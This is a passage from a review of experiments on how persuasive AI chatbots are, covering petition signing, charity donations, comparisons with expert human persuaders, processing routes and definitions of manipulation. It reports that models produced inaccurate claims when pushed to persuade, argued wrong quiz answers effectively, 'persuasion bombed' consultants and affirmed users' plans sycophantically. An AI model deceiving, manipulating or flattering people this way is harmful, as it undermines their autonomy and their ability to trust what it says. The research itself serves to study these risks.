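| Identity labelling | Describes the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
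| Anticipated regret | Has the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Gives evidence that individual actions have measurable results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gives facts and expert findings that make the cause seem urgent | 16.2 |

Several of these strategies resemble ones in the 2019 list. Emotional activation is an emotion appeal, and anticipated regret is close to guilt, which coders also counted as an emotion appeal. Information about impact resembles a logical appeal that shows a donation's tangible effect. Implementation intentions go further than donation information, the only strategy associated with more donations in 2019, because the person makes a plan instead of just hearing how to donate.

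Commitment escalation is related to foot-in-the-door. Foot-in-the-door starts with a small request that the person grants, whereas the early steps here are only words. This experiment is still a much better test than Jessie's requests for a larger donation, because the researchers randomly assigned who would get the strategy.

An LLM doesn't always follow the strategy in its prompt, so the researchers also asked people what they had experienced, such as feeling strong emotion or making a plan. Each strategy mostly produced the experience it was meant to produce, and the combined strategy produced nearly all of these experiences.

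All eight strategies clearly beat the neutral conversation, but the ranking among them is less certain. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the gap between any two has a margin of error of around four points, so the 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and issue information is probably real. The combined strategy's lead over planning (2.5 points) or escalating commitments (3.1 points) could be due to chance.

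The second experiment also had no plain prompt, which had been hard to beat in the 2025 experiments, so nobody knows whether a model told only to get a signature would have done just as well. There is a hint in the first experiment, where prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised signing by about 13 points and information about the issue raised it by about 12.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

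Information still changed opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. In the second, it was again among the best strategies for raising support, but it ranked last for signatures.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared each version's effect on support with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Versions that people said taught them more also raised support more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative.

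These correlations treat each version of the conversation as a single data point. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models with three kinds of prompt) and the second had eight. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship in the second experiment is still possible. The effects on signing were also close together, so chance accounts for a good part of the differences between them, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The information prompt is stronger evidence of a split between opinions and actions, because it did well on one but not the other in both experiments.

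The near-zero correlation suggests that a researcher can't pick the best strategy for getting signatures by looking at which one changes opinions most. It doesn't mean that the people who signed hadn't changed their minds, because it compares strategies rather than individuals. On average, conversations raised both support and signing.

The researchers explain the split with a distinction from political science between persuasion, which wins over the unconvinced, and mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. When they divided participants by their initial views, the effects on support appeared mainly among people who hadn't already backed the petition, and the effects on signing mainly among those who had.

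Suppose one person doubts that mother pigs suffer on farms, and another has believed it for years but has never signed anything about it. Facts might raise the doubter's support from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, a large change but still not enough to get them to sign. The supporter would learn little from those facts, but making a plan to sign now, while the page is open, might lead them to sign without changing their opinion.

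Part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who starts at 7 out of 7 can't go higher but can still sign. The researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the result. The comparison was exploratory. The researchers also didn't assign people their initial views, so supporters and doubters may differ in other ways that affect whether they sign.

If the distinction holds, an experiment that measures only opinions would miss much of what a persuasive chatbot could do in an election, where turning out supporters can matter as much as winning over opponents. It would also be a poor guide to which strategies to watch for. Some of the eight strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition, yet every one of them raised signing by at least 16 points.

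Signing a petition is still a small request that takes a minute or two, and the participants were already being paid to talk to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think campaigns may find it harder to get people into such a conversation than to choose the right strategy.

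## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Until 2026, the evidence suggested that AI persuades about as well as people do. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) reached that conclusion from 121 experiments with agents such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and put the average advantage of LLMs at 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale with a typical standard deviation of 32 points, that is less than one point, and the upper limit is about three. About three quarters of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance, so LLMs probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others, but 12 comparisons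 are too few to show which. Seven of the 12 used single written messages instead of conversations, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One of the seven studies had people debate a live opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave 900 people a topic, a side to argue and ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details such as the person's age, education and party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than against a human without them. When it didn't, the odds were 21.9% higher, which could easily be chance. The paper originally reported that the details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and found that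 this difference could also be chance (P = 0.07). That fits the 2025 experiments on political opinions, in which personal data added less than half a point.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with more skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, collecting 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policy issues by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement before and after. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all used the information prompt, which had changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments.

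| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 132 people from an online recruitment site | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 world championship debaters, who chose their issues, did research and had about 90 minutes of practice | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 employees of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

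The experts had a financial incentive to persuade people, since the debaters could win £1,000 bonuses and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control group, but the AI moved them nearly twice as far. The AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 points counting only the AI conversations from the same experiment.

The gap between ordinary people and world-class debaters was about 3.6 points, smaller than the gap between the debaters and the AI. Individuals within each group differed little once the researchers allowed for chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and no individual outdid the AI. This standard deviation is unreliable for the debaters, who averaged only 18 conversations each. The analysis detected no differences among them, so the researchers used the figure for all groups combined.

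In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than AI's. As in the 2019 donation conversations, though, the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to questions when someone was hard to convince.

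### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The debaters may have lost because they had too little experience of persuading strangers by text. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment. Coaching may not explain the whole improvement, because the coached and uncoached debaters took part in different experiments.

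The researchers also tested a throttled version of the AI, which had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and write about as much. Normally, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the uncoached debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The models didn't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to reach an overall average of 51 words. If the first half of the messages had averaged 60 words, for example, they would have asked for 42 in the second half.

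Throttling made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. The expert debaters matched it only when they had been coached and the AI had been throttled.

Because people got the normal or the throttled version at random, this is good evidence that the handicap caused the loss. It doesn't separate the effect of length from that of speed, since the researchers changed both. Waiting a minute and a half for three sentences is also less pleasant, and people's ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6.4 points. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, almost twice as much, which suggests that the handicap reduced the AI's value as a source of information more than it reduced people's enjoyment.

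The chat interface slowed the human persuaders too. Nobody could paste in text, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would lose less time.

Similar limits on message length may explain some of the earlier ties between AI and humans. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), a second model shortened GPT-4's messages and matched them to the user's style. Participants discussed five policy questions in Hebrew on Telegram, knowing whether their partner was a bot. They changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 23.6% after talking to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small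 to detect a modest difference. It also had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so it could not show how many answers would have changed anyway. Both studies also used an older model, so brevity is only one possible reason for the ties.

AI probably has advantages over human persuaders besides volume. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared posts of up to 280 characters that asked for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote some, and people trained in behavioural science wrote the others. In a second experiment, the human writers were laypeople with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. In both experiments, readers gave slightly more in response to the AI's posts, although it couldn't write more than the humans or reply faster. However, the readers were dividing a bonus of only ten cents.

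### More claims, true or not

The normal AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the throttled one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer differed reliably in their effect.

If the missing claims explain the whole loss from throttling, each would have added about 0.17 points, a little over half the rate in the 2025 experiments. This suggests diminishing returns. The researchers allow for them by using the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount, which here would be about 2.6 points. Using the logarithm also makes these results easier to reconcile with the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which shorter replies with about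 a third fewer claims worked just as well. At 2.6 points per doubling, the expected loss is about 1.5 points, which is just within that experiment's margin of error.

Throttling didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims either, because it also removed explanations, examples and answers to objections. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims might persuade: each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. The last is Tom's rule, and the data can't distinguish it from the other two.

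In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that LLMs express more conviction. They paid participants for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for succeeding, tried to steer participants towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The table shows how often participants chose the answer the persuader argued for.

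| Persuader's aim | Claude | Paid humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones. This may be partly because many people would have picked the right answer without help, which left little room for either persuader to raise accuracy. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. People who deal repeatedly with an unreliable adviser may learn to discount its advice, which an experiment with one conversation per topic would miss.

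The AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 results doesn't seem to come from sounding more convinced. The AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for such wording didn't reduce its lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people discussing policy could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Ratings of how informative a chatbot is are therefore a poor measure of whether it gives people accurate information. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were much less accurate, so the amount of false information people received depended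 on the model, and they were unlikely to notice the difference.

### Donations to Save the Children

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children, the charity from the 2019 and 2020 donation studies. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

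Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The difference was 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), mostly because donors gave larger amounts to the AI. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

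The AI, Claude, achieved this with information about impact, which had been less effective for petitions than planning or escalating commitments. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were for planning (15.0 points) and escalating commitments (12.6 points), though the AI's instructions included neither. It may have used them anyway, or people who had just been generous may have rated their partner highly on everything.

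The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way. Their usual donors had given an average of about £36 of their own money, whereas the participants were dividing a £1 bonus in a text chat. The AI was much better at this task, but the experiment can't show who would raise more on a doorstep.

Whether the AI is trying to raise money also matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither the AI nor the human advisers were told to persuade.

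The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and shared facts about the charity more often, and people rated its advice as far more convincing. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without talking to either. None of these differences was statistically significant, and given the margin of error, the AI's advice is unlikely to have raised donations by more than about £1.

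One reason may be that the AI went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to users averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. A lot of information is apparently not enough to change a decision if the adviser isn't pushing for a particular choice.

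### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect on opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

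About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. Much of the effect that lasts through the first few weeks therefore probably fades later, although the models and issues differed.

The people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The AI group gave 1.4p more than the canvassers' group, with an interval of −2.2p to 5.0p, which rules out a difference close to the original 14.7p.

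The small effect on opinions is still informative, because people who were only being polite to the researchers, or clicking without much attention, would have had little reason to give a shifted answer months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to object. If so, the ELM predicts that the AI's effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders, since opinions that people have examined less carefully tend not to last. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. But the intervals allow either to have kept about a quarter or almost nothing, so this is weak evidence about which route persuasion took. The researchers also hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments.

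### Text, strangers and paid participants

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for paid studies and was talking to a stranger. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but those subgroups don't include people who would never agree to such a conversation. People might also find a doctor or friend they trust more persuasive than a debating champion they have never met.

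Reaching people is a separate problem from persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods, but that the traditional methods are much easier to scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in people's everyday chatbot use, found that stealth persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

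The humans also had to persuade by typing, without a voice or a face. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a rare comparison by voice, using a Chinese lender's phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers, then had humans call everyone from the sixth day. By day five, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Once humans took over, they closed most of the gap within weeks, but a difference of just under one point persisted for most of the following year.

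Among borrowers who answered their first call, those called by the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those called by a human, and those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The AI callers were scripted systems from 2021 to 2023 with obviously synthetic voices, and their conversations were about half a minute shorter than the human callers'. An LLM with a natural voice might hold a better conversation, but borrowers who knew it was a machine might still find it easier to break a promise to it.

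## Experiments on how people process a chatbot's arguments

AI persuaders make more claims than human ones, and persuaders who make more claims change more minds. People may be weighing each claim (the central route), or they may just be impressed by the number of claims (the peripheral route). The difference matters because only people who weigh claims have much chance of rejecting poor ones.

### Evidence for both routes

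Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that models persuade the way anyone does, by citing evidence and making arguments. Several earlier results fit this. In the petition experiments, support rose most after the conversations that people said taught them the most, and GPT-4 had much less effect on conspiracy beliefs when its prompt barred it from using evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues go further. They assign LLM replies to the central route because those replies rely on logic and evidence, and human replies to the peripheral route because those rely more on emotion and social pressure. But they infer this from the messages alone, and the same message can persuade by either route.

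False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. This is the most striking evidence for the peripheral route, but it is weaker than it looks, because people can think carefully about a claim without checking whether it is true. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a policy cut hospital waiting times by 30% in Denmark. The user can think hard about whether waiting times matter and whether the policy would work at home, and still have no way of knowing that the chatbot made the figure up. Petty and Cacioppo would count this kind of thinking as the central route.

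Length is similarly ambiguous. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher says that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two a human persuader wrote. It also used more words of seven letters or more, which may have made it seem more authoritative. The length and the long words could both be cues, but the researcher also credits practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands, which is part of the content.

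Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that long, fast replies may leave people less opportunity to object. If so, speed should work like distraction in the older experiments, making weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so.

How long the effect lasted doesn't show which route produced it either. The ELM doesn't specify how long opinions formed by each route should last, so the fact that one-seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months could count for or against the central route. A useful test would compare two groups whose opinions initially shifted by the same amount, one because of arguments and the other because of cues. Repetition can also make a cue's effect last, and a chatbot that gives 25 reasons for a conclusion has repeated the conclusion many times.

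*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for 18 weeks after GPT-3.5 argued with them about policies such as legal kidney markets. Most changes in attitude lasted at least a week, and how long they lasted depended on whether the arguments were utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative. The thesis did not compare the central and peripheral routes to persuasion.

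### Arguing back less with a machine

Objections are a more direct sign of what people are thinking. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies with a co-author, Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino doesn't give the size of these effects.

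In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to change the other person's mind, which seems pointless with a machine.

People who argue back less may still be thinking just as much. The AI label may have made people think less about everything, which would make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. Or it may have reduced only their objections, the kind of bias the ELM's fifth postulate describes, which would make both more persuasive. People might also have kept objecting silently without typing their objections. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the strength of the arguments under each label and asking people afterwards to list their thoughts.

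It is also unclear whether an AI label generally makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that the LLM was either an AI tool or a human expert and found no significant difference. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports a similar result from a study that described GPT-4o as a human expert, as ChatGPT or as a layperson.

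Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to reduce belief more when it was labelled as an AI than when it was labelled as a human, but found the opposite. Their 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and most debated it with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. To make the "human" label convincing, the researchers added a backstory, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Compared with a chat about the fire department, belief fell by 7.9 points on a 100-point scale with the AI label and 13.8 with the human label.

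Ballot and colleagues also asked how much people had looked for flaws in the replies. The difference between the labels wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06) and was apparently in the opposite direction to Tomaino's, with slightly more objections to the "AI". People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the human label's advantage. But they gave those ratings after the debate, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem more neutral. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the human-label group more trusting than the AI-label group.

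Beliefs about COVID-19 probably matter more to people than beliefs about the best time to exercise, which may explain some of the disagreement. But on a simple reading of the ELM, the source should matter less when the topic is important, and Ballot and colleagues found a large difference. They suggest that people who care about a topic may treat the source as extra evidence instead of a shortcut. That also fits the ELM, so an effect of the label doesn't show which route people used.

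*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how beliefs about a chatbot affect people's thinking. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 argued with 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control works as its supporters hope. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

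Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in the effect (95% interval 16% to 40%). DiGiuseppe and Robison considered whether people had used the warning as a shortcut for dismissing the chatbot, which should have made them put less effort into the conversation. The warning might also have stirred their party loyalty, which could have led them to dismiss the evidence or argue more. The researchers had an LLM compare the 2,010 usable transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive.

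People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had become dismissive, so the warning seems to have biased their thinking rather than replaced it. The transcripts can't prove that arguing protected them, because people who were already unconvinced would also have had more to argue about. Arguing back may not always help. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem and often questioned its suggestions. The model responded with what the article calls "persuasion bombing".

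### Conversation as a way to make people think

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, set out to test the ELM directly. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' political and social views in the classroom. It used one of four approaches:

1. A single generic message.
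2. A single message tailored to the person.
3. A six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for the other side.
4. A six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order, because conversation should make people think more and the interview should also avoid provoking objections. Instead, the two messages and the arguing conversation had similar effects, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points overall. The interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views of immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points.

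*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* presents this as a reason to revise the theory, but the ELM predicts that more thinking helps only strong arguments. Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments much the same across conditions, which made the comparison fair but left that prediction untested. If the arguments were only fairly good, extra thinking could have produced agreement and objections about equally.

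Some treatments lasted only seconds, so the conversations may not have made people think much harder. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged nine minutes and did persuade people more than a message.

The motivational interview on education performed weakly, but it still shifted opinions even though GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments. The number of claims therefore can't explain the shift. People may have persuaded themselves with their own thoughts, which the ELM counts as elaboration, or they may have sensed which answer was expected.

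### Need for cognition and political knowledge

Two studies of AI persuasion measured need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pools three experiments and finds that the persuader's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. After the researchers corrected for having examined ten traits, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). They suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking were less willing to work through fluent, information-dense arguments.

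*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports the reverse. The people whose opinions LLMs changed tended to have a higher need for cognition and more trust in LLMs. Both results are consistent with the ELM if the arguments were weak in one study and strong in the other. But neither result tests the theory, because the theory predicts how need for cognition and argument quality together affect persuasion. The first analysis adjusted for whether the persuader was arguing for the truth, but a persuader can give poor arguments for a true answer.

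According to Scientific American, people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable in a set of experiments with political chatbots. They may have been less able to spot weak arguments, or they may have had more to learn.

### Persuading without asking questions

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* uses a game to show what can happen when a persuader supplies a lot of information without finding out what the other person needs. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others know and want. In the game, the persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals' effects, and the target doesn't know four of them.

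In one example, the persuader favours proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes safety and the fast development of LLMs. If the persuader says that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals everything good about B, the target chooses B and the persuader loses the game.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded. In half the conditions they could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest they had to ask or guess.

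| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Scripted bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing an assigned role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing an assigned role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own views | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 revealed facts 5.3 times per game, about twice as often as human persuaders (2.5), and it used the same approach with real people. The researchers calculated that the information o3 gave people in the role-playing games with hidden values would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

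The researchers connect this with the ELM. People who process messages by the peripheral route may respond to general-purpose tactics such as verbosity, so a persuader hardly needs to understand the people being persuaded. The researchers predict that humans may outperform o3 at persuading targets who think carefully, and propose an experiment that varies how targets process the messages.

The gap between people and the bot isn't by itself evidence that people used the peripheral route, though. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while a person could switch without losing anything. In the role-playing games, people never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. People with their own views could also change their minds about what they valued, perhaps after careful thought. The 94% success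 rate comes from only 18 games, after the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment.

### Belief after every message

Most experiments measure opinions only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* also asked people for their opinion on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" after each of GPT-5's messages. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their beliefs moved. The 44 people in one group shifted by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back.

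An average effect can therefore hide a large difference between people. But the method divides people into however many groups the researchers specify, so these two groups may be the ends of a continuum.

Belief should have risen steadily if each new claim added the same amount. An early jump could mean that people reacted to a first impression, or that the best arguments came first and later ones added little. The drift back might have happened because people took time to form objections. Asking for a rating after every message may also make people think harder than they would in an ordinary chat.

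Appeals to authority, a classic peripheral cue, were associated with less persuasion. The evidence from this experiment is weak (32 people, p = 0.048), but the same association appeared in the 750 debates the researchers analysed from Salvi and colleagues' study. The appeals were not randomly assigned, so persuaders may have cited authorities more often when someone was resisting.

### Separating the number of claims from their quality

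A version of the 1981 exam experiment, with a chatbot in place of the recording, could distinguish between weighing claims and counting them. Researchers would first test a pool of true claims for strength, as in 1981. The chatbot would then use either five or twenty claims, all strong or all weak, to argue for a policy that would affect the participant next year or not for ten years. The ELM makes these predictions:

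| Change in the number of claims | Policy in ten years | Policy next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From five to twenty strong claims | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| From five to twenty weak claims | More persuasive | No more persuasive, perhaps less |

As with the nurse's scripts, the results for the weak claims are the informative ones. If twenty weak claims persuaded people more than five did, even when the policy would soon affect them, then caring about the answer would offer little protection against a chatbot that just makes more claims.

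Keeping everything else the same would be hard. A prompt that asks for better arguments, like one in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) that tells a model to "focus on the quality of your reasoning", could also change the length, tone and number of claims. The chatbot would need to take its claims from the tested pool and answer objections without inventing new ones. Neutral background could be added to the short version to make it as long as the long one, so that people weren't responding to length. Participants could list their thoughts afterwards, which would show whether the distant policy had made them think less.

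Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that fifteen extra weak claims moved uninvolved people by 4 points and didn't move involved people at all, and that opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 800 people in each of the eight groups, or roughly 6,300 in all, which is fewer than took part in the second petition experiment.

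## When persuasion becomes manipulation or deception

The ELM's two routes can't separate fair persuasion from unfair persuasion, because a person can weigh a chatbot's claims carefully and still end up believing something false, or barely listen and still make a sensible choice. Philosophers and AI researchers define the difference in other ways, and their definitions conflict on some common cases.

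### Definitions of manipulation and deception

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose the nurse who phones Ruth asks a friendly question, learns that Ruth once lost a child, and for that reason tells her about the girl with pneumonia. Ruth doesn't know why she is hearing this story. By this definition, the nurse is manipulating her even if everything she says is true.

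Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2012) focuses on how influence affects a person's reasoning. Influence can bypass reasoning by working outside awareness, or counter it by arousing a feeling that the person notices but that conflicts with their better judgement. Suppose Tom says he can't spare £10 this month, and the nurse replies that he will have to live with it if a child dies. She is countering his reasoning openly, and he may pay even though he can see exactly what she is doing. Michael Klenk (2022) likewise argues that some manipulation happens in the open.

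El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapt these ideas to text that AI generates. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does.
2. It exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
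3. It does so in a way likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

The conditions include neither secrecy nor intent. Leaving out intent makes the definition easier to apply to chatbots, because nobody has to establish whether a program had it.

Without the third condition, most persuasion by the peripheral route would count as manipulation. If Tom gives because an independent body rates the charity highly, he has used a good mental shortcut, and his decision is no worse for it. The condition does introduce some vagueness, because people can disagree about when a decision has got worse.

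El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. A chatbot that frightens someone into exercising with a made-up statistic causes process harm because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves, even if they end up fitter. Honest persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome. In one of their examples, someone accepts good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

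They treat deception as manipulation that produces false beliefs. Some definitions require intent, but a 2023 definition by Peter Park and colleagues requires only that a system induce false beliefs systematically, in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. That covers the models in the 2025 political experiments, which became less accurate when researchers prompted or trained them to persuade, although in most cases nobody had asked for falsehoods. A chatbot that gets a date wrong while answering a history question would be mistaken rather than deceptive.

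### Facts that mislead and feelings that inform

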